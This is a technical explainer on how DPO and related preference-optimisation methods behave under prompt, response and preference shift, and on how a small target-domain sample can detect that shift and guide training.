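# Preference optimisation under distribution shift: using a small target-domain sample to guide training

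## What does preference optimisation assume about its training data?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses to make it more helpful or less likely to produce harmful text. It usually happens after developers have pre-trained the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text and fine-tuned it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). One widely used method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

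Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, observe that popular preference optimisation methods, including DPO, often assume that the training data represent the deployment environment well enough, and that changes in users' behaviour or preferences break this assumption. The assumption is easy to overlook because most of DPO's derivation does not need it. The training data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person, or a model acting as judge, preferred. Developers often cannot collect many pairs in the setting where the model will work, so they train on a large dataset from elsewhere, called the source data. The process that produced this dataset is the source distribution. The target distribution is the prompts, responses and user preferences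 that the model will encounter in deployment. A difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

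$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model itself, known in this literature as the policy $\pi$, to maximise

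$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason implies that a reward model is dependable only near the responses it learned from.

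### The DPO loss

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation begins with a single prompt. After division by $-\beta$ and some rearrangement, maximising the RLHF objective turns out to be the same as minimising the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

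where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy with high-reward responses made exponentially more likely, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the tilt steeper.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. The way round this is to solve the equation for the reward:

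$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ in the first term on the right with the model being trained gives the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of that model's probability of a response to the reference policy's. The second term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, depends only on the prompt. It cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

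What remains is a formula for the probability of a label in terms of two policies. The last step is to choose the parameters $\theta$ of the model $\pi_\theta$ that make the labels in a dataset $D$ most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \beta\,(o_\theta - o_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

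Here $o_\theta$ is the log of the odds between the two responses under the model, meaning its probability of $y_w$ divided by its probability of $y_l$, and $o_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference policy. The margin $m_\theta$ is the implicit reward of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$, with the terms regrouped by policy. When training starts, the model equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, most strongly for pairs in which $y_l$ currently has the higher implicit reward.

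Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000. Spread over a response of 200 tokens, this is a change of only about 5% per token.

Every step up to the cancellation of $Z(x)$ holds for each prompt separately, however rare the prompt. The dataset $D$ enters only at the last step, which averages the loss over it. Jian and Yang (2026) argue in *TPO* that minimising this average over observed comparisons implicitly assumes that the training and deployment distributions match.

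The recipe in the original paper also calls for sampling both responses to each prompt from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged that developers would rather reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset's responses is unavailable, they suggested first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses. This brings the reference policy closer to the source data but doesn't reduce any mismatch between the source data and deployment.

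Four other methods appear alongside DPO in experiments on distribution shift:

- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *KTO*, needs only single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, drops the reference policy and adds a penalty on the rejected response to the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss.
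- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF traditionally uses, and it clips its objective to discourage large changes to the policy in one update.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards, and instead scores each response against the average of a group of responses to the same prompt.

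GRPO has nothing to do with group robust preference optimisation, a different method that some papers shorten to the same four letters.

KTO and ORPO, like DPO, average over a fixed dataset. PPO and GRPO instead generate new responses during training. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) scores these responses with a reward model trained on preference pairs, so there both methods still rely on the same assumption about the source data, through the reward model.

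### Three places where source and target can differ

Write $b$ for the label. The probability of a complete preference pair is then a product of three factors:

$$p(x, y_1, y_2, b) = p(x)\; p(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; p(b \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

Jian and Yang use this decomposition, as does the poster version of *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift*. It holds for any distribution, so if the source distribution $p_S$ and the target distribution $p_T$ differ, they differ in at least one factor.

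Prompt shift is a difference in the first factor, meaning that some prompts are more common in one distribution than in the other. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) give a fairly clean example in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on comparisons between summaries of news articles, with the same annotators labelling both.

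Response shift is a difference in the second factor, where the prompts are the same but the responses being compared come from a different source. Lin and colleagues produced it by keeping the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and generating new responses with a different model. Mixed data can also cause it. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that training responses can combine text that humans prefer with text that language models produced. Training itself also causes response shift, because the policy's responses become less like those in the dataset as it improves.

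Preference shift is a difference in the third factor. The probability of each label changes even though the prompt and both responses are the same. One test case on the same poster mixes labels that reflect American culture with labels that reflect Indian culture, then tests on the Indian ones.

Researchers disagree about which of the three factors (prompts, responses and labels) deserve attention. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that robustness should mainly concern the labels, because prompts and responses usually come from a well-understood process under the developer's control, while human preference is inherently noisy and more data are unlikely to remove the noise. This argument is persuasive for developers who choose the prompts and generate the responses in-house, but much weaker for those who download someone else's dataset and control none of the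 three factors. Jian and Yang model shifts in prompts and labels but hold responses fixed, because an offline dataset contains a fixed set of response pairs. This simplifies the mathematics, but a deployed model will still write responses that the dataset does not contain.

Two common causes of shift can each affect more than one factor. One is a change in group proportions. Suppose two groups of users judge the same pair of answers, and 80% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer the cautious one. If the first group supplies 10% of the labels, the cautious answer wins 35% of the time; if it supplies 90%, the cautious answer wins 75% of the time. The majority preference changes even though no individual has changed their mind. Groups also tend to ask different questions, so a change in their proportions will often produce prompt shift as well. The other cause is time. Users bring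 new topics and habits, and what they count as a good answer can change too.

### A running example

A developer building an advice service has 10,000 preference pairs from a general advice forum. About 1,000 of them (10%) concern health, whereas 80% of the service's prompts will. The relevant judges for the service are clinicians, who prefer more cautious answers than forum voters do. The developer also has a target sample (a small set of examples drawn from the target distribution) of 400 pairs from the service, labelled by clinicians. If the sample is representative, about 320 of those pairs concern health.

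The forum pairs compare answers that members wrote, while the service's pairs compare answers from the developer's model, so there is a response shift in addition to the other two shifts.

| Factor | Source data | Target distribution | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts occur | One tenth about health | Four fifths about health | Prompt shift |
| Which responses the judge compares, given the prompt | Two answers by forum members | Two answers by the developer's model | Response shift |
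| Which response the judge prefers, given the prompt and both responses | The forum voters' choice | The clinicians' choice, usually more cautious | Preference shift |

The cautious answer could win more often in the target sample than in the forum data without a preference shift, because forum voters may also favour caution on medical questions and the target sample contains more of them. There is a preference shift only if clinicians and voters would label the same two answers to the same question differently. "One tenth about health" is also a coarse description of the prompts. Forum members may ask about diets and sleep while the service's users ask about drug interactions, which would be a prompt shift within the health category as well.

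### The loss the developer wants and the loss the data give

Let $\ell(\theta; x, y_1, y_2, b)$ be the DPO loss on one pair. The developer wants the parameters that minimise its expected value in deployment,

$$L_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_T}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y_1, y_2, b)\big].$$

Training on the forum data minimises the average of $\ell$ over 10,000 source pairs. For a fixed model, that average estimates $L_S(\theta)$, the same expectation under $p_S$. The two quantities differ by

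$$L_T(\theta) - L_S(\theta) = \sum_{x,y_1,y_2,b} \big(p_T - p_S\big)(x,y_1,y_2,b)\;\ell(\theta; x, y_1, y_2, b),$$

and the number of source pairs does not appear in this expression. Collecting more of them makes the estimate of $L_S$ more precise and leaves the gap where it was.

An invented example shows the effect of prompt shift alone. A model has an average loss of 0.45 on general questions and 0.65 on health questions. Health questions make up 10% of the source data and 80% of the target data, so the source loss is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.47 and the target loss is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.61. If the loss on single pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 10,000 fresh forum pairs has a standard error of only 0.005. The developer would therefore have a very precise estimate of the source loss, which is 0.14 lower than the target loss.

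In principle, prompt shift need not affect the result of training. A model flexible enough to fit every prompt perfectly, with unlimited data covering all of them, would reach the same optimum whatever the proportions, because the best policy for one prompt does not depend on how often another occurs. But real models share parameters across prompts and learn from finite data, so the proportions matter. With nine general pairs for every health pair, the average loss mostly reflects performance on questions that the service will seldom receive.

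Preference shift can harm a model even when it fits the source data perfectly. For example, a health question might have a bold answer and a cautious one, where forum voters prefer the bold answer 70% of the time and clinicians only 20%. The loss on forum labels is lowest when the model gives the bold answer a 70% probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.85 in its favour. At that margin, the expected loss is 0.61 on forum labels and 1.03 on clinicians' labels. The untrained reference policy has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69 on both. For this question, perfect training on the source data therefore leaves the model worse for clinicians than no training. The lowest possible loss on clinicians' labels is 0.50, which requires a margin in favour of the cautious answer.

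The 400 target pairs give an unbiased estimate of $L_T$ for any model whose training and selection did not involve them. But with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.025, five times that of the forum average. The developer can also use the target pairs in training, for example to estimate importance weights for the forum pairs (an example's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the source distribution). But a model tuned on those 400 pairs will tend to perform better on them than in the service.

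## How much do DPO and similar methods lose outside their training domain, and why?

The losses in the advice-service example were invented. Karouzos and colleagues measured real ones by training models on one domain and testing them both there and on another. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and OLMo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and six methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. Each method faced three transfers:

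- Summarisation, from Reddit posts to news articles by CNN and the Daily Mail.
- Question answering, from a Reddit forum for engineers to one for cooks.
- Safety, from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

Their source-only results apply to a developer who has no target data. The model first learns from demonstrations in the source domain and is then trained on source preference pairs with the preference method.

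For summarisation and question answering, the win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which another language model, GPT-5-nano, picks the trained model's response over one written by a person. GPT-5-nano receives the two responses in random order. The generalisation gap is the win rate on the source domain minus the win rate on the target domain. For safety, an automated moderation model scores the responses, and a higher score means safer responses.

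### The source-only results

Summarisation produced the largest differences between methods. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

| Training, all on source data | Source win rate | Target win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
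| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

DPO's gap is about eight times GRPO's (the paper rounds this up to ten), and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain. But their win rates on the target domain, news summaries, differ by only 0.69 points, which gives a developer who cares about that domain almost no reason to prefer one over the other. If the two results were independent, a test would need roughly 40,000 prompts per model to clearly distinguish a difference that small from chance.

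The gaps differ because the source scores differ. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO raised the target win rate by 22.0 points, GRPO by 22.7 and PPO by 23.6. On the source domain, DPO added 30.3 points, GRPO added 3.0 and PPO lost 15.3. So all three methods learned something from Reddit preferences that also improved news summaries, but DPO also learned a good deal that helped only on Reddit. PPO has a negative gap partly because it got worse at the task it was trained on. The paper attributes this decline partly to forgetting and to PPO's known instability.

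A large gap therefore does not show that DPO harmed performance on the target, and choosing the method with the smaller gap can lead to much worse target performance. Supervised fine-tuning has a smaller gap than DPO, but its target win rate is 22 points lower. Source-only DPO also scored slightly higher on the target than supervised fine-tuning on the target's own news summaries, which reached 54.90.

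Another weakness of the gap is that it compares scores on two different tests. The model has to beat different human summaries in each domain, and one set may be easier to beat. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 29.01 before any of this training. OLMo-3-7B had a gap of only 2.64 on the same two tests, so test difficulty can't explain all of the gap, and some of it comes from the base model.

The question-answering results show that a small gap can be equally uninformative. Win rates on the two forums stayed within about eight points of each other in every configuration. On cooking questions, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 61.37 with no training, 60.08 after fine-tuning on engineering answers and 61.45 after DPO on engineering preferences. There was hardly any improvement to carry over. The judge may also have missed a real loss. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model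 gave a long explanation of how they keep hot fat from smoking and catching fire, which Karouzos and colleagues read as an engineer's answer to a cook's question. Models trained only on the source forum scored three to four points lower when the judge was instructed to penalise such answers.

On safety, the absolute scores matter more than the gap between domains. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs scored 43.90 on cybercrime and 39.50 on violence. The gap is only 4.4 points, but most responses in both domains were unsafe. The paper takes the weak results on violence as confirmation that refusing cybercrime requests does not transfer. They seem to be poor evidence for that, since the model had not learned to refuse cybercrime requests reliably. The choice of method also mattered. Applied directly to OLMo-3-7B, without fine-tuning first, KTO scored 76.49 on violence and DPO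 scored 58.12.

It is also unclear how far the summarisation results reflect the methods themselves. The paper's main text gives DPO a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but its table of settings gives $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate it lists for PPO and GRPO. If the table is right, part of the contrast could come from DPO's higher learning rate. Comparing the methods at matched distances from the reference policy would help to settle this.

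### What the same training would have achieved on the target domain

A fairer way to measure the loss is to train the same model once on source labels and once on target labels, then test both versions on the target domain. Karouzos and colleagues could not do this for DPO because they had no human preference labels for news summaries.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, mainly in weak-to-strong training, where a large model learns from labels produced by a smaller one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The team trained a small model on half of a preference dataset, then used it to label the other half for a larger model. They also trained the larger model on the original labels, which they call gold labels, and this comparison is the most relevant here.

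The measure is pairwise accuracy, the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing would get 50. Three public datasets of helpfulness preferences gave these results for Llama-3.1-8B with gold labels:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |
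| Anthropic Helpful | 67.76 | 72.64 | 71.47 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.26 | 64.67 | 77.31 |

Each column is a single test, and in every column the model trained on the matching dataset scores highest, by 3.8 to 11.7 points. These differences are well outside the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations below one point. The amount of data does not explain them, because HelpSteer3 supplied by far the fewest training pairs and the model trained on it was still the best on its own test.

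The drop in score from source to target can exaggerate the loss from distribution shift, because the target test may be harder. The student trained on weak labels from HelpSteer3 scored 75.74 there and 54.42 on Anthropic Helpful, a fall of 21.3 points to barely above guessing. But even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful's gold labels scored only 72.64 on that test, so the student's shortfall against it was 18.2 points. With gold labels from HelpSteer3, the shortfall was still 11.7 points, so that much came from training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic Helpful. The other 6.6 points came from the weak labels.

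That was one of the worst cases. Across all transfers, including three harmlessness datasets and a second model family (Qwen3), Le and colleagues report an average shortfall of 6.37 points for the students, with 5.22 from the change of dataset and 1.15 from weak labels. The shortfall was only 1.01 points when the training and test data came from the same dataset, so a developer who tested only on held-out source data would have seen almost none of the problem.

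A larger model does not necessarily transfer better, because its extra capacity can go into learning the training domain. Qwen3-8B, trained on gold HelpSteer3 labels, beat the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher by 3.5 points on HelpSteer3 but scored lower on Anthropic Helpful (58.40 against 59.43).

Le and colleagues suspected that training overwrites general knowledge with features of the source data, and they tested a remedy called ANCHOR, which adds a penalty when the student's internal representations of a response move away from those of the original pre-trained model. With ANCHOR, the part of the shortfall due to weak labels fell from 1.15 to 0.23 points, but the students were still 5.45 points behind models trained on the target domain. This is roughly what one would expect, since the penalty can keep the student from learning mistakes but provides no information about what the target's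 judges prefer.

These results don't show which kind of shift caused the loss. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens, compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and its prompts are more than three times as long. The datasets also used different labelling procedures, with UltraFeedback's labels coming from GPT-4. Prompts, responses and preferences therefore all changed together, as the paper acknowledges. The results also concern reward models, and we don't know how much a few points of accuracy would change win rate. There is some evidence that the two are connected, though. When the reward models had to pick the best of four responses, students trained with ANCHOR chose correctly 2.2 percentage points more often than those trained without it.

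### What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

PPO and GRPO inherit the errors of such a reward model, and DPO's implicit reward can have the same errors. DPO also has a problem specific to it, because its loss only weakly constrains responses outside the dataset.

Multiplying the model's probabilities for both responses in a pair by the same number leaves the margin, and so the loss, unchanged. If both probabilities fall, other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities for a prompt add up to one, but the loss does not depend on which responses those are.

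Suppose a health question has only three possible answers, and the forum data compare two of them. Here are the reference policy and two policies that training could produce:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Third answer, in no pair | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Policy B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

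Policies A and B both make the preferred answer nine times as likely as the rejected one. At $\beta = 0.1$, both have a margin of 0.22 and a DPO loss of 0.59, even though A usually gives the answer that voters preferred and B nearly always gives an answer that nobody has assessed.

The RLHF objective can distinguish A from B, because it depends on every answer the policy might write. Suppose the rejected answer has a reward of 0 and the preferred answer has a reward of 0.22, which matches the margin. Then A scores higher than B unless the reward model assigns the third answer more than about 0.32. The reward model was not trained on any comparison involving the third answer, so that reward is an extrapolation, but B wins only if it is well above the reward of the answer people preferred.

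The derivation of DPO starts from the RLHF objective and arrives at the same optimum, but it assumes that the comparisons determine the reward of every response to a prompt, up to a constant that cancels. The data fix the implicit rewards of two responses relative to each other only if a chain of comparisons links them. Many datasets contain a single pair per prompt, so they link only two of an astronomical number of possible responses.

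When each pair has a single label, the data always show $y_w$ beating $y_l$, so widening the margin always lowers the loss, and training can keep pushing the probability of $y_l$ towards zero. In the derivation, $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from the reference policy, but for a pair like this it only changes how quickly the loss falls as the policy moves. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps determine where the process stops.

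Real models start at the reference policy rather than jumping to something like policy B at random. Because they use the same parameters for every prompt and response, an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar responses. This is why DPO works on new questions, but it also makes behaviour on responses outside the data depend on which responses the network represents similarly. The developer can test that behaviour on the source domain, but needs target examples to test it on the target domain.

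### The coverage argument for online methods

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) explains the difference between offline methods such as DPO and online methods such as PPO in terms of coverage. Roughly, a dataset covers a policy if the responses that the policy tends to write are not too rare in the data. If $\mu$ is the distribution that the dataset's responses came from, one way to measure coverage is the largest value of

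$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

over all responses. A small value means good coverage. For policy B the value is infinite, because B usually writes an answer that has no chance of appearing in the data.

An offline method can return any policy that fits the pairs, and B fits them as well as A does. To be sure of a good result, the developer would need data that cover every such policy, which in practice means every response the model could write. An online method needs less, because its KL penalty rules out policies that stray too far. Any policy $\pi$ that does at least as well as the reference policy on the RLHF objective must satisfy

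$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r],$$

since the reference policy's own KL divergence is zero. If all the reward model's scores lie within a range of width $R$, rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\leq\; \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

So the data need to cover only the policies inside this limit. The online method can enforce the limit because it samples responses from the current policy during training. If the policy begins to favour an answer that is in none of the preference pairs, that answer appears in the samples, receives a reward score and counts towards the penalty. DPO does not generate responses during training, so it cannot detect this change.

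How much protection this gives depends on $\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 10, which is not very restrictive because it would allow a typical response from the new policy to be about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. The argument also depends on the reward model being accurate wherever coverage is good.

For distribution shift, the more serious limitation is that coverage concerns responses to the prompts used in training. Reddit pairs cover hardly any summaries of news articles, whichever method uses them. An online method trained on Reddit posts generates new summaries of those posts and scores them with a reward model trained on Reddit preferences, so the coverage argument doesn't imply that it should do better on news. Karouzos and colleagues offer a related explanation for GRPO's small gap. They suggest that online methods don't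 repeatedly train on a fixed set of source preferences, and that the KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model. That could explain why GRPO gained so little on Reddit, but not why it would have an advantage on news, and in their results any such advantage was negligible.

### The shift that training itself creates

Even if the service's prompts and judges matched the source data exactly, training would still move the policy's responses further and further from those in the data. After enough updates, the policy may write answers quite unlike the ones people compared, and the labels would then be less and less informative about its actual choices.

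Some of this movement shows up as less varied responses. For each of 500 prompts, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 news summaries per model and measured how much they differed in meaning, with 0 meaning identical. The score was 0.46 after fine-tuning on Reddit data alone, 0.24 after DPO, 0.35 after GRPO and 0.21 after PPO. The narrower range after DPO and PPO may be acceptable or even desirable for news, but it means that many of the responses in the original pairs no longer resemble anything the policy would write.

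The obvious remedy is to have people label fresh pairs from the current policy, which is expensive. Weighting the old pairs is cheaper. It relies on an identity that holds for any quantity $f$, provided that $\mu$ gives some probability to every response that $\pi_\theta$ can write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right].$$

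The fraction is an importance weight. A response that is twice as likely under the current policy as under $\mu$ counts double. If the two responses in a preference pair were sampled independently, the pair's weight is the product of their fractions. Multiplying the DPO loss by this weight gives an estimate of the average loss on pairs that the current policy would generate. The calculation uses only the probabilities of responses already in the dataset, so it needs no target sample or new labels.

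The formula is hard to use directly for two reasons. First, the weights become extreme because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than $\mu$ did, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A few pairs can then dominate training. Second, $\mu$ is often unknown. If forum members wrote the answers, there is no model to supply their probabilities.

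Three methods deal with these difficulties differently:

- Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) leaves out $\mu$ altogether. It weights each pair by how likely the current policy finds both responses, and averages over tokens so that long responses do not end up with negligible weights.
- Importance-sampled direct alignment algorithms (IS-DAAs) apply the idea to DPO and its relatives with the reference policy in place of $\mu$. They cap the weight at a maximum value, which accepts some bias in return for more stable training.
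- Off-policy corrected reward modelling applies it to RLHF. As reinforcement learning moves the policy, the developer retrains the reward model on the same labelled pairs, with more weight on those that resemble the policy's current responses.

In the DPO versions, the weights also slow the endless widening of margins. As the model makes a rejected response less likely, that pair's weight shrinks, so the pair has less influence on later updates. For this to work, the weights must be treated as constants when computing the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by making both responses in a pair improbable, which would move it towards something like policy B.

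Substituting the reference policy for $\mu$ is reasonable when the reference policy generated the responses, as recommended in the original DPO recipe. With a downloaded dataset, the quality of this approximation is unknown, though fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses first should improve it somewhat. No choice of weights can help with responses missing from the data, such as the third answer in the example, which appears in no pair.

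For the advice service, these methods would put more weight on forum answers that resemble those of the developer's model. This would bring the training data closer to what the service's clinicians will see, because they will be comparing answers from that model. But the prompts would still come from the forum, and health questions would still make up about a tenth of them unless the weights happened to differ by topic. The labels would also still come from forum voters.

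## What can a small target sample reveal about the shift?

The developer of the advice service has 400 labelled pairs from it, and different parts of a pair reveal different shifts. The prompts alone are enough to detect a prompt shift. Detecting a response shift also requires the responses, and detecting a preference shift requires the labels. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, explain that unlabelled target data indicate how the inputs differ, but any method that adapts without target labels must assume something about how the two domains are related. If the assumption is false, the method can fail.

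### Detecting prompt shift without labels

The simplest check is to count. If 320 of the 400 prompts concern health, the estimated share is 80%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02,$$

or 2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%, nowhere near the forum's 10%. For a difference this large, even 40 prompts would have been enough.

Counting only finds differences that the developer thought to look for. A classifier two-sample test can find others. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure, which for the advice service would be:

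1. Mark the 400 service prompts with a 1 and 400 randomly chosen forum prompts with a 0.
2. Shuffle all 800 and split them into two halves.
3. Train a classifier on one half to predict the mark.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
5. Compare that accuracy with what chance would produce.

If the two sets of prompts came from the same distribution, the expected accuracy would be 50%, with a variance of $1/(4n)$ for $n$ held-out prompts. For 400 prompts, the standard deviation is 2.5 points, so an accuracy above about 54% is evidence of a shift at the usual 5% level. The 50% baseline requires equal numbers of prompts from each set. If the developer used all 10,000 forum prompts, a classifier that always predicted "forum" would score 96%.

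The same paper gives a formula for the chance of detecting a real shift. With 400 held-out prompts, that chance is about 64% for a classifier whose true accuracy is 55%, and about 99% for one whose true accuracy is 60%. Training on more of the prompts may produce a better classifier, but it leaves fewer for the test. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers from different subfields of a machine learning conference, using test sets of 138 to 394 examples. The test detected the difference in essentially every trial. But subfields probably differ more in vocabulary than many pairs of prompt sets do.

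In the running example, a rule that assigns every health prompt to the service and everything else to the forum would correctly classify 80% of service prompts and 90% of forum prompts, an average of 85%. Doubling its 35-point advantage over chance gives 0.70. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) shows that this is a lower bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound equals the true distance only for the best possible classifier. An accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't rule out a shift, because a better classifier might still detect one.

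The developer can repeat the test with health prompts only, to check whether the service's users ask different health questions from forum members. Reading the prompts that the classifier assigns most confidently should show what the difference is, such as many questions about drug interactions. (The classifier's predicted probabilities can also supply importance weights.)

A classifier can tell the two domains apart accurately even when the shift is harmless. If forum posts usually open with a greeting and service prompts don't, it could separate them almost perfectly, although the greeting may not affect the quality of the model's answers. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) make this point about planning decisions in *Deciding When to Decide*. In their example, demand for police rises evenly across a city. A shift test would detect the change, but the best boundary between police districts stays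 the same.

To detect response shift, the classifier needs responses as input. Comparing forum answers directly with the service's answers would also pick up the prompt shift, because health answers look different from other answers. A cleaner test is to have the developer's model answer a sample of forum prompts and train the classifier to distinguish the model's answers from the members' own. Response shift may be the easier kind to detect. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports that unfamiliar responses were generally easier to detect than unfamiliar prompts and reduced reward models' accuracy more.

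### Ranking accuracy on the target pairs

Researchers usually first use the target labels to measure the pairwise accuracy, or ranking accuracy, of a model trained on source pairs. For a DPO model, a pair counts as correct when its margin is positive.

Suppose the model ranks 72% of 2,000 held-out forum pairs correctly, but only 256 of the 400 service pairs, or 64%. The standard error of the second figure is 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 59% to 69%. The forum figure has a standard error of 1 point. For the difference, the standard error is

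$$\sqrt{2.4^2 + 1.0^2} = 2.6 \text{ points},$$

so the fall is 8 points, with an interval from about 3 to 13. The developer can be fairly confident that accuracy fell, but not whether the fall was minor or severe.

Research on reward models under shift typically uses more data. Le and colleagues used test sets of 915 to 2,332 pairs, which gives standard errors of roughly 1 to 1.6 points. Test sets of that size are large enough to detect differences of four or five points between models, but with 400 pairs such differences are close to the limit of detection.

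Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. If the model ranks 26 of 40 pairs about drug interactions correctly, its measured accuracy is 65%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 78%. The true figure could be no better than guessing or higher than the forum average. Splitting the whole sample into ten groups of 40 can also suggest differences that aren't real. Even if the true accuracy were 64% in every group, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would differ by about 23 points on average.

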